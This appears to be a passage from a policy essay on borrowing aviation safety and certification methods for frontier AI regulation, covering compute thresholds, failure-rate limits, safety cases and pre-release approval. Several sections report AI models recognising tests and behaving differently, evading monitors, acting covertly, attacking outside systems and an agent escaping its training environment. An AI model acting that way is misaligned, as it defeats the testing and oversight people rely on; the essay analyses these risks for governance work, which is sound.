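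A lower compute limit would also cover the small laboratory. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests 10^24 FLOP, and the other treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set limits between 10^21 and 10^25. But a lower limit also covers many models that pose little danger, and in the race models of Han and colleagues, regulating low-risk development does more harm than good.

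### Why compute is easy to count and ages badly

An outsider can estimate training compute from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. If a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the total is about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer can do the same sum before training starts, so it knows in advance whether the rules will apply. Compute does well on three criteria that SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider when it recommends changes to the definitions each year: how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how simple the test is, and whether anyone else can verify the answer.

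Training compute is a decent proxy for capability because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. But this is only an observed pattern, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. If, for illustration, they cut it to a third each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 4 × 10^24 in three. The three-year figure is below both the EU's and California's thresholds.

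As developers buy more chips, more of them pass any fixed threshold. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies.

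These two trends support moving the threshold in opposite directions. It should rise as the leaders' training runs grow if the aim is to regulate the frontier, but fall as dangerous models require less compute if the aim is to regulate those models. California's annual review is mainly about the frontier, although the legislature also found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future. Anthropic expects that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall. A rising threshold makes some sense for limiting competition that leads developers to cut safety, since the competitors that matter most are close to the lead. But it would not address the risk from a small laboratory's model, which is just as useful to a terrorist as a large laboratory's.

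People also disagree about which compute to count. California includes compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. It does not include the compute a finished model uses to work through a hard problem, although some models do much better when they use more of it.

Governments once tried and failed to use technical measurements to distinguish military aircraft from civil ones in law. The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having an air force, so the victors needed a way to tell the two apart. Their experts replied that this was impossible, but the governments insisted. ICAO's *Secretariat Study on "Civil/State Aircraft"* (1994) recounts that the resulting "Nine Rules" of 1922 used criteria such as engine size, speed and load. Many civil aircraft soon met the criteria for military ones, and governments abandoned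 the rules.

Revising the threshold frequently would help. Proposals range from a yearly meeting of states in Geneva to a review every couple of months, which is very fast for an international body. It would probably be safer for a treaty to state the threshold's purpose and leave the number to a document that is easier to change.

### Measuring capability instead

Capability is a better target than training cost because the harm a model can do depends on its abilities, but capability is much harder to measure. Developers can only test a model that exists, so they may not know before training whether the rules will apply. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the wording of a test can significantly change a model's score, and that nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability.

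Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model can answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon.

This matters less when deciding who is covered than when deciding whether a model is safe. If coverage only requires a developer to run fuller tests, a cheap screening test can wrongly flag some harmless models without doing much damage. A baseline could therefore cover any model that exceeds either a compute limit or a set score on a few standard tests. The small laboratory would be covered if it took the tests and reported the results honestly. Somebody would still have to decide which of the many small developers must take the tests.

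A capability threshold can become outdated too. The campaign group PauseAI proposed covering models that developers expect to outperform GPT-4, which was released in 2023. By late 2026, that would cover many models far behind the frontier.

### Release or development

An airliner harms no one until it flies, so an aviation authority can make its main check after the manufacturer has designed and built the plane. An AI model can do harm before its developer releases it. It can attack outside systems during a test, as several models did in 2026. The developer may also give the model wide access to internal computers, or use it to train a stronger successor. Anthropic points out that a model that is safe to release is still dangerous if someone can steal it.

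The American state laws cover more than the release of models. California's covers a developer as soon as it begins a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 FLOP. Large developers must plan for the risks of using their models internally and send the state a summary of their assessments, normally every three months. New York has similar duties, and a large developer must also file a disclosure statement with its ownership and contact details before developing a frontier model in the state. Neither law requires anyone outside the company to approve a model before the company starts using it. Anthropic's framework would have developers include internal models in their public risk reports if those models are substantially riskier than the ones they sell.

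A company racing to automate its own research could avoid a release test by keeping its best model in-house. But regulating development has drawbacks. Rival states can see when a model is released, whereas checking a model that is still in training means giving outsiders access to a company's most valuable secrets. Partly for this reason, Trager and colleagues would have each state's own regulator deal with its companies. They also warn that states may try to use a monitoring body to obtain other countries' technology. The EU is trying a middle course. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

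One compromise would be to increase a developer's duties in stages. The developer would notify its regulator before a large training run, secure and test the model before using it widely inside the company, and complete the full check before release. Compute would work well as the trigger for notification, since the developer knows roughly how much it plans to use. Capability test results could determine what is required after that.

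Some proposals would restrict development much more. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10^23 FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, four times the treaty's upper limit, so the treaty would ban every model that SB 53 regulates.

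### Open weights

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, and users can remove the safeguards. A rule can therefore do little about the model itself after release. California and New York treat publishing weights as deployment, since their definition includes making a model available for copying or modification.

The laws mostly do not cover people who alter the model afterwards. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A group that downloaded the hypothetical publisher's model and used a little compute to remove its safeguards would probably not be covered either, because both states define a frontier developer by the compute it has itself used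 or intends to use.

A baseline could drop the money test for anyone who publishes the weights of a model above the compute or capability limit, and require tests of the model with its safeguards removed. Only the publisher can test the model before everyone has it. There is a reasonable case for treating open-weight publishers lightly, because outside researchers can study their models closely and small companies can build on them without depending on a few large suppliers. But these benefits do not make a dangerous model less dangerous. The rule would not affect most open-weight models, since most are well below any sensible limit.

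### The civil and military line

Article 3 of the Chicago Convention, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series (1948), applies the treaty only to civil aircraft. Aircraft "used in military, customs and police services" are state aircraft, which cannot fly over another country without that country's authorisation. An aircraft's status depends on how it is being used at the time. In ICAO's reading, ownership, registration and markings are only evidence of that use, so an airliner could be a state aircraft while carrying troops and a civil one on its next flight.

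Trager and colleagues propose a similar exclusion for AI. They define civilian AI as all AI except what is built under direct state authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. They expect serious risks to appear first in private companies, which do most frontier development. Governments can also copy existing civilian regulation in aviation and shipping, but would probably take much longer to agree on military arms control. A civilian regime could then test methods that armed forces might accept later.

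States seem more likely to sign an agreement that covers commercial AI but exempts military systems. Governments can open a commercial product to common rules without revealing much about their weapons, and they probably wouldn't have signed the Chicago Convention in the middle of a war if it had covered their air forces.

Excluding military systems leaves a bigger gap for AI than for aviation. A badly designed military aircraft mostly endangers its crew and the people below, but a military model that escaped control or was stolen could cause harm in many countries. The large laboratory's model might also serve a tourist and an army planner at the same time. By Trager and colleagues' definition it would still be civilian, because no state ordered it for military use. But they also say that the distinction depends on the context in which people use the technology, which would make the model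 both civilian and military. Treaty drafters would have to choose between these two tests.

A test based on who ordered the model keeps the large laboratory's commercial models inside the baseline, even when an army uses them. An obvious way around the test is for a government to pay for the next training run as a defence project, which would remove it from the baseline, and for the company to sell a civilian version later. Rivals would have to treat that project like a developer in a country that had never joined. Three committees of air experts considered a similar problem between 1919 and 1922. Each concluded that no measure could prevent the conversion of civil aviation to military purposes without also holding back civil aviation, and converting an AI model may require only a new contract.

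States also tend to classify things in whatever way suits them. In October 1985 American military aircraft forced an EgyptAir flight to land in Sicily because it was carrying people believed to be connected with the hijacking of the cruise ship *Achille Lauro*. The captain considered the flight a civil charter, while the United States called the plane a state aircraft, citing the armed military personnel on board and the flight's secrecy. Four months later Israel made the same claim about a Libyan airliner it had intercepted. Libya produced the aircraft's civil certificates, and ICAO's Council condemned Israel. As of 1994 no ICAO body had officially interpreted the line between civil and state aircraft.

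Aviation has managed with this vagueness for decades because a few flights whose classification is disputed do not endanger all the others. There are far fewer frontier AI projects than flights, and a single misclassified project might be the most advanced.

A narrower exclusion that exempted military uses of a model, but not the model itself, would reduce the problem. A company would then have to meet the baseline before selling a defence model to civilians or using it in its own research. SB 53 similarly excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk but still covers companies that sell to the government. Models that a state builds and keeps for itself would remain outside the baseline. Article 3 offers a modest precedent for these, since it requires states to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their own aircraft. An AI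 treaty could likewise require governments to protect their military models from theft and contain them during tests, although other states would have very little ability to check that they did.

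## Setting the required level of safety and showing it is met

A baseline that covers the right developers must also specify how safe their models have to be. In aviation, any one system failure that could destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. American laws on frontier AI set no comparable limit. California's SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, but it sets no limit on how likely such harm may be.

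### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to Concorde. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on rule 25.1309 for aircraft systems, recounts how British regulators worked it out in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents from all causes at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that roughly a tenth of these came from the design of the aircraft's systems, which left systems with a budget of one accident per 10 million hours. Adding up the probability of every hazard on an aircraft would have been a huge job, so they assumed that there were no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share:

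1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The one-tenth share was a rough estimate, and the figure of one hundred was an assumption to keep the arithmetic manageable. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* starts from a different accident rate, about four per million hours in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four per 10 million hours, which regulators tightened to one per 10 million because they wanted new aircraft to be safer. Both accounts reach the same figure from different starting rates, so it seems to have been at least partly a policy choice.

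The FAA adopted the approach in 1982, and its terms now match EASA's. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA also plans to apply the limit to electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over crowded areas.

Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 airliners of one type and each flies 60,000 hours. A failure with a probability exactly at the limit has about a 6% chance of ever happening in the fleet. That roughly fits the FAA's definition of an "extremely improbable" failure as one not expected on any aircraft of the type. But if all 100 possible failures were at the limit, the fleet would have about six such accidents. The FAA does not treat the limit as a target for the accident rate, and has kept it because systems in service have been acceptably safe.

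Since nobody tests a part for a billion hours, engineers combine failure rates that are easier to establish. In one of the FAA's examples, one component fails once in a million hours, and another, which can break without anyone noticing, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being broken already, so the chance of losing both is one in a billion per hour. Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the components fail independently, so manufacturers also have to look for shared causes, such as a fire that burns through both sets of wiring. A single failure must also never be enough to cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability.

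AI developers use a similar arrangement when one model monitors another for bad behaviour. If the first model misbehaves once in a million tasks and the monitor misses one case in a thousand, the same multiplication gives one undetected case in a billion tasks, provided the two fail independently. That assumption would be very hard to defend, because a capable model might misbehave mainly when the monitor is likely to miss it, and a monitor built from the same model may have the same blind spots.

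### Severity classes and software

The one-in-a-billion limit applies only to the worst failures. The table shows the FAA's five severity classes and the matching software levels from DO-178C. Aviation authorities accept this 2011 standard, from the American standards body RTCA, for airborne software. The last column gives the number of objectives a manufacturer must meet at each level.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
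|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
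| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 |

Failures must be classified correctly because a failure's class determines which designs are acceptable. Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both 737 MAX crashes, as "major" in normal flight because it assumed pilots would correct it within seconds. MCAS took its readings from a single sensor, which would have been unacceptable if Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic. The FAA's 2024 guidance, which followed a 2020 act of Congress, puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them.

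Software gets a level instead of a failure rate because it does not wear out. A fault in the code is present from the first flight and appears on every aircraft whenever the inputs trigger it. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, since nobody can work out all the states it could be in. DO-178C therefore regulates how the manufacturer develops the software. At level A, engineers must trace the code to written requirements and show that their tests exercised every condition that can change a decision in the program. Someone other than the author must check much of this work.

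A manufacturer that meets all 71 objectives has shown that it developed its software very carefully. Regulators accept this as sufficient even for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, although nobody has measured how often the software will fail.

This practice depends on code that people can read. A frontier model consists of a vast quantity of numbers set during training, and engineers cannot trace an individual number to a requirement. Negotiators could easily copy aviation's figure into an AI treaty, but most of the method that supports the figure would not work for AI.

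### What testing can prove

Developers cannot show that aircraft software is safe enough just by testing it for a long time. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA explained why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial. The chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, but cannot claim a lower figure with the same confidence.

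Showing a failure rate of one in a billion per hour this way takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. If the 38.7 million airline flights of 2025 averaged two and a half hours each, the world's airlines together would need about 31 years of flying at the 2025 level. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

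Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from the rate at which faults become rarer as programmers fix them, but this still takes far too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority output. This helps only to the extent that the versions fail independently, which nobody can show at such low failure rates. In an earlier experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) ran 27 separately written versions of one program through a million tests, and several versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

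The 3/n rule applies to AI models too. The table assumes a model that people use a billion times a day.

| Tests passed without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day this would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 300 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

An AI system used a billion times a day could pass all 1,000 scenarios in a test and still fail 3 million times a day. Most of these failures would probably be harmless, depending on what the test counts as a failure. If the scenarios are about help with biological weapons, the number of failures would be much smaller, because most uses have nothing to do with the subject.

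Testing a model is far cheaper than flying an aircraft. At one cent each, 3 billion tests would cost $30 million, which a large developer could afford. Grading the answers is harder. An automatic grader that raised a false alarm once in a thousand tests would leave 3 million transcripts for people to check, and one that missed half of the real failures would double the upper limit that the tests could place on the failure rate.

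Deliberate misuse is a bigger problem, because the rule assumes that uses are drawn at random from the same pool as the tests. Someone who wants help with a weapon tries one wording after another until one works, and may then publish it. A model that fails on one request in a billion could fail nearly every time for people who know which request to make.

### Models that recognise tests

The 3/n rule also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. An aircraft wing bends the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but a frontier model may detect signs that a situation is artificial. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked them to identify which came from tests and which from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where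 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. Much stronger models have come out since, and they are probably better at telling tests from real use.

There is some evidence that models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions, and its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. They also found that models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being evaluated, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use.

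If a model can recognise tests, its results can greatly understate its failure rate in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it considers real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises none of 1,000 test scenarios, its chance of passing them all is about 0.004%. If it recognises 990, only the other ten provide any information about its behaviour in use, and its chance of passing all 1,000 rises to about 90%. A tester who did not know this would then report a failure rate below 0.3%, although the true rate in use is 1%. Running more tests of the same kind would help very little.

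Car regulators had a similar problem with Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests. Researchers measured emissions while the cars were being driven on the road and found that some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The equivalent for AI would be to build tests from real tasks and keep checking the model's behaviour after release. Checks after release come too late for a failure that does its damage the first time it happens, but developers could also check the model while only their own staff are using it.

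Developers have begun to do some of this. OpenAI now monitors everything its GPT-6 Astra model does, including its written reasoning, and requires an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. But Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that Astra was better at avoiding monitoring. If models continue to improve at this, evidence from real use may become less reliable just as regulators come to depend on it more.

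### How aviation is dealing with machine learning

Aviation regulators now face part of this problem too, because manufacturers want to put neural networks into aircraft. In about 2020, Mark Roboff chaired a joint committee that the standards bodies SAE (as G-34) and EUROCAE (as WG-114) had set up to find a way of certifying neural networks. He wrote in Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety* that existing standards offered no clear route, since nobody can follow the workings of a neural network as they would ordinary code. Roboff suggested borrowing from pilot licensing, where examiners rely on flight school and a check ride without inspecting how a pilot's brain works. The AI counterparts would be representative training data and demanding simulator tests.

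Testing a frontier model is in some ways like examining a pilot. The FAA considers it infeasible at present to calculate the probability of pilot error, so it asks whether a crew would notice a problem and could reasonably deal with it. A frontier model's behaviour is probably more like a pilot's than a mechanical part's. But examiners know a lot about how people behave outside the exam, while evaluators know much less about how models behave outside tests. A pilot's bad habit also affects one aircraft at a time, whereas every copy of a model has the same faults.

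Pilots also know when they are on a check ride. Airlines partly compensate for this by analysing recorded data from routine flights, as ICAO's standards require for large aircraft.

Roboff's committee planned to have a method ready by autumn 2022 but was still drafting it in 2025. The draft focused on networks that finish learning before they enter service and left out those that keep learning in flight.

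EASA sorts AI by how much it leaves to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work together with one, and Level 3 is advanced automation, where the person may be far away or absent. EASA set up an AI task force in 2018, published its first usable guidance for Level 1 in 2021 and proposed guidance for Level 2 in 2023 (Barr and Imroz, 2025, *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry*). A June 2026 edition added Level 3 and reinforcement learning, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

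Binding rules are further behind. EASA's November 2025 proposal covers only systems that assist people or cooperate with them, so it excludes Level 3. The comment period closed in March 2026, and in September Ryan reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal is supposed to adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

A camera system that recognises runways shows how EASA's guidance works. The manufacturer first defines the conditions in which the system may operate, such as the kinds of runway, the light, the weather and the angle of approach, and must show that its training and test images cover them. It then freezes the network, tests it on images kept out of training, and adds a monitor that warns the pilot when an image falls outside those conditions.

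Developers of frontier models could not easily draw up such a list of conditions for every use, because people can ask a general-purpose model for almost anything, but they could do it for particular uses. For example, a baseline might require a developer to define and test the conditions in which a model may control laboratory equipment, and to block that use under any other conditions. This would help prevent accidents with the equipment, but would do little about a model that gives dangerous advice in ordinary conversation.

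### Capability thresholds and safety cases

Most AI companies that have published safety policies use capability thresholds rather than a numerical limit on acceptable risk. A company names a dangerous ability, tests for it, and commits to certain safeguards once a model has it. For instance, if a model can give a beginner serious help with a biological weapon, the developer might have to add filters against such requests and protect the model from theft. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies, including firms from South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates but none from China.

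Capability thresholds are much easier to apply than probability thresholds, since a test can show whether a model has an ability, but they don't specify how well the safeguards must work. OpenAI promises to slow or stop development if continuing would pose an "unacceptable safety risk", but what counts as unacceptable is a matter of judgment. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models likewise requires each signatory to set its own criteria for acceptable risk. Companies can also weaken their policies, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to stop training. An international baseline would at least have to set common thresholds and minimum safeguards, or a developer could gain time by choosing easier ones.

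An international baseline would also need common rules of evidence, because two developers can test for the same ability and get different results. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an evaluation should disclose, including the exact system, the tools it could use, the methods used to draw out its abilities, and the checks on the results. The FAA similarly says that manufacturers should justify their assumptions, data and methods. If they cannot validate an important assumption, they should build in extra caution or show that their conclusion holds without that assumption. Applied to AI, the rule on unvalidated assumptions would mean treating a model as having a dangerous ability unless the developer could show otherwise.

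A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the biological weapons example, the main claim might rest on three others: that the filters stop nearly all dangerous requests, that users cannot get around them, and that nobody can steal the model. The developer would give evidence for each claim, and a reviewer would look for the weakest. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe.

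The easiest of these arguments to support is that a model lacks dangerous abilities, but fewer developers can make it as models improve. A model that seems to lack an ability might also have recognised the test and hidden it. Developers of the strongest models will increasingly have to argue that their controls are sufficient or that the model is trustworthy, and the evidence for these claims is weaker.

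A safety case can also be a formality. In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and broke up over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that those involved had mostly assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and that the safety case had left many hazards unresolved. A frontier developer under commercial pressure would have at least as strong a reason to assume from the start that its model is safe. Safety cases are probably still the best way to combine many kinds of evidence about a model, provided that someone competent is looking for flaws in them.

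### A numerical limit on catastrophe

Some researchers do want a numerical limit. Gan used the forecasters' example of a government cap on each company's estimated risk of catastrophe. Regulators could derive a cap as the British did for Concorde. Suppose governments would tolerate one AI catastrophe in 1,000 years, and that there are ten frontier developers, each of which could cause a catastrophe in ten different ways. If the risk is divided equally, each developer's limit is a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and the limit for each of its ten possible catastrophes is one in 100,000.

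The arithmetic is no cruder than that used for Concorde, but Concorde's regulators began with an accident record and could compare their limit with later experience. For AI, years without a catastrophe would be very weak evidence that developers were meeting the limit. If ten developers each went ten years without one, that would make 100 developer-years, and by the 3/n rule each developer's annual risk could still be as high as 3%, which is 300 times the limit.

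Any estimate would therefore depend heavily on expert judgment, and developers would have an incentive to choose optimistic experts. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests using a limit on risk to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds when deciding about a model. That seems sensible, since an error in a risk estimate would then be less likely to decide by itself whether a dangerous model goes ahead.

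Aviation's severity classes may be more useful for AI than its limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Regulators could set limits for lesser failures that happen often enough to count, such as an agent deleting files without permission or a filter letting through a dangerous answer that an expert judges useless in practice. They could use these counts to compare companies and to see whether a developer's safeguards were getting better or worse. The counts would not prove that a catastrophe was sufficiently unlikely, because the worst failures may have different causes.

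### OpenAI's proposal for successive limits

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed that rival laboratories agree on how capable their models may become. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested perplexity as a common measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely next words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

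On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) sets out their two principles. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

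Altman and Brockman argue that laboratories must follow the same rules so that cautious ones do not fall behind. They point out that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of its training environment, and they say this came at "a real competitive cost". A common limit on capability would also address the weakness Gan found in rules about safety spending, which is that they leave developers free to go as fast as they like.

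The post leaves the most difficult parts undefined. Constantin points out that it does not specify where the first limit is, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. The education researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a monitoring condition could restrict laboratories quite soon if models like Astra are already harder to monitor. But until someone defines "sufficient safeguards", each laboratory could decide for itself that it had them.

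Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objected to using loss alone as a limit because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it is the weaker model.

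According to 凤凰网, Kaplan also objected that a developer could easily adjust its training to make the loss look worse while the model stayed just as capable, and that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. He considers reinforcement learning more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

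These objections are strong against using loss as the only measure, but weaker against using it as one of several. A model's ability to evade monitoring is closest to what OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on, and evaluators could test it directly. They might instruct a model to misbehave secretly in 300 tasks and count how often the monitors caught it. If the monitors caught it every time, the 3/n rule would put their miss rate below 1%. The true rate could be higher if uninstructed misbehaviour were harder to spot than instructed misbehaviour, so a baseline using this test would need a wide margin.

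Perplexity would be awkward to use between the United States and China. Developers calculate it on models they have not released, so another state would have to trust their figures or get access to the models. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's scores shows competitors more clearly where it stands, but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. A Chinese laboratory, however, would be revealing its own position to the American companies it was trying to catch.

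## Certifying a model before release

Aviation authorities decide whether a new airliner is safe enough before it carries passengers, through a process called type certification, but American AI developers can release a frontier model without anyone's approval. Several proposals would change that by borrowing from type certification. They differ mainly in how early the checking starts and whether the checker can stop a release.

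### How an authority approves an aircraft

Certification starts long before there is an aircraft to test. According to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the manufacturer briefs the FAA on the design and applies for a type certificate. The FAA then assigns a project manager, decides how many staff it needs and makes a first assessment of the risks.

The next step is to set the certification basis, the list of rules that this design must meet. Many are very specific. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for certifying AI models along FAA lines, gives the example of emergency lights, which must keep working for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. If a design has features that the ordinary rules don't cover, the FAA adds special conditions. The double-deck Airbus A380 had 32. The FAA can also grant exemptions or accept an equally safe alternative.

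The manufacturer then writes a compliance plan stating how it will show that the design meets each rule, whether by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. The FAA has to accept the method first, so the manufacturer can't easily see the results and then pick a test its aircraft passed.

The manufacturer builds prototypes and does most of the testing itself. FAA inspectors check that the prototypes match the design, and FAA pilots repeat some of the flight tests. For each rule, somebody has to make a finding, a formal decision that the evidence shows compliance. Once all the findings are made, the FAA issues the type certificate. The factory needs a separate production certificate, which shows that it can keep building aircraft that match the approved design.

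The manufacturer's duties last as long as the aircraft type stays in service, a stage called continued airworthiness. The manufacturer reports defects and updates its maintenance instructions, and the authority can order repairs or ground the whole fleet.

Certifying an aircraft takes years. EASA gives manufacturers of large aircraft five years to demonstrate compliance and extends that limit only for good reason, according to its *From idea to the sky*. In the United States, an application to certify an airliner is also valid for five years, under the federal rules that CustomsMobile reproduces. *Certification of Aircraft, Design and Production* explains that the agreed rules normally stay fixed for the same period, which gives the manufacturer a stable target. Good public figures on cost are hard to find, partly because certification costs are hard to separate from the cost of testing that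 manufacturers would do anyway.

### Approval before training

*Certified Safe* contains the most detailed AI version of this process, in which a hypothetical Federal AI Administration approves a large model once before training and again before deployment.

To get permission to train, the developer describes the model and its training data, the timetable, the safety measures and the security of the data centres. It also predicts how well the model will perform at various checkpoints, which are intermediate versions saved during training. The regulator compares these predictions with the results as they come in. If the model does better than predicted, the developer must revise its forecast and may have to tighten security. If the model matches the best existing models a third of the way through training and is still improving fast, the regulator could halt training. Developers have a reason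 to forecast honestly, because overestimating performance means paying for security they don't need and underestimating it risks a pause.

While the model trains, the regulator writes the certification basis and the developer plans its tests. The developer then runs the tests, and the regulator repeats a sample of them, preferably without revealing in advance which ones. To do this, the regulator needs full access to the model, including its weights. An approved model gets a "deployment card" that lists the permitted uses. Any other use is illegal, including use inside the company.

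*Certified Safe* rates five of the scheme's problems as serious. Two are the difficulty of writing a complete list of requirements and the difficulty of showing that a model meets them. Aircraft designers work from detailed rules developed over decades, while the first certification basis for AI would have to rely much more on general principles. A third problem is that a company could secretly use an unapproved model internally, or get one model approved and run another.

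### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's framework proposes lighter requirements than *Certified Safe*, although Amodei compares its approach to the FAA's. Developers would test their models for the four risks he lists and publish a summary of the results when they release a substantially more capable model. They would also publish a risk report on their models at least every six months. Starting within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to regularly engage an independent evaluator to examine its models and publish a review of its risk report.

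A government agency could act on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not completed or published the required documents.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

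This is weaker than a type certificate. An airliner cannot enter service until the FAA approves it, while under Anthropic's framework a developer can release a model unless the agency has already found a violation. The framework also doesn't tie the evaluator's review to a particular release. A developer could publish a risk report in January and release a stronger model in March, relying on its own tests, and the public might not see an outside review of that model until the summer. Amodei seems to go further in his essay, calling for mandatory third-party testing and for governments to block or reverse the release of models that fall short.

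Anthropic also suggests limiting the agency's power, either by requiring it to go to court for every remedy or by requiring it to treat equally capable models alike, with a quick appeal for any developer that objects. These limits would make it harder for a government to punish a company it dislikes. Another option would let the agency act only on the four grounds and never on its own assessment of the risk. The serious drawback is that the agency could do nothing about a danger that its own scientists discovered but the developer and the evaluator had missed. It might be better to let the agency use its own evidence to issue a temporary order that expires unless a court upholds it. Anthropic proposes such orders for imminent catastrophic risks.

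### OpenAI's framework and the executive order

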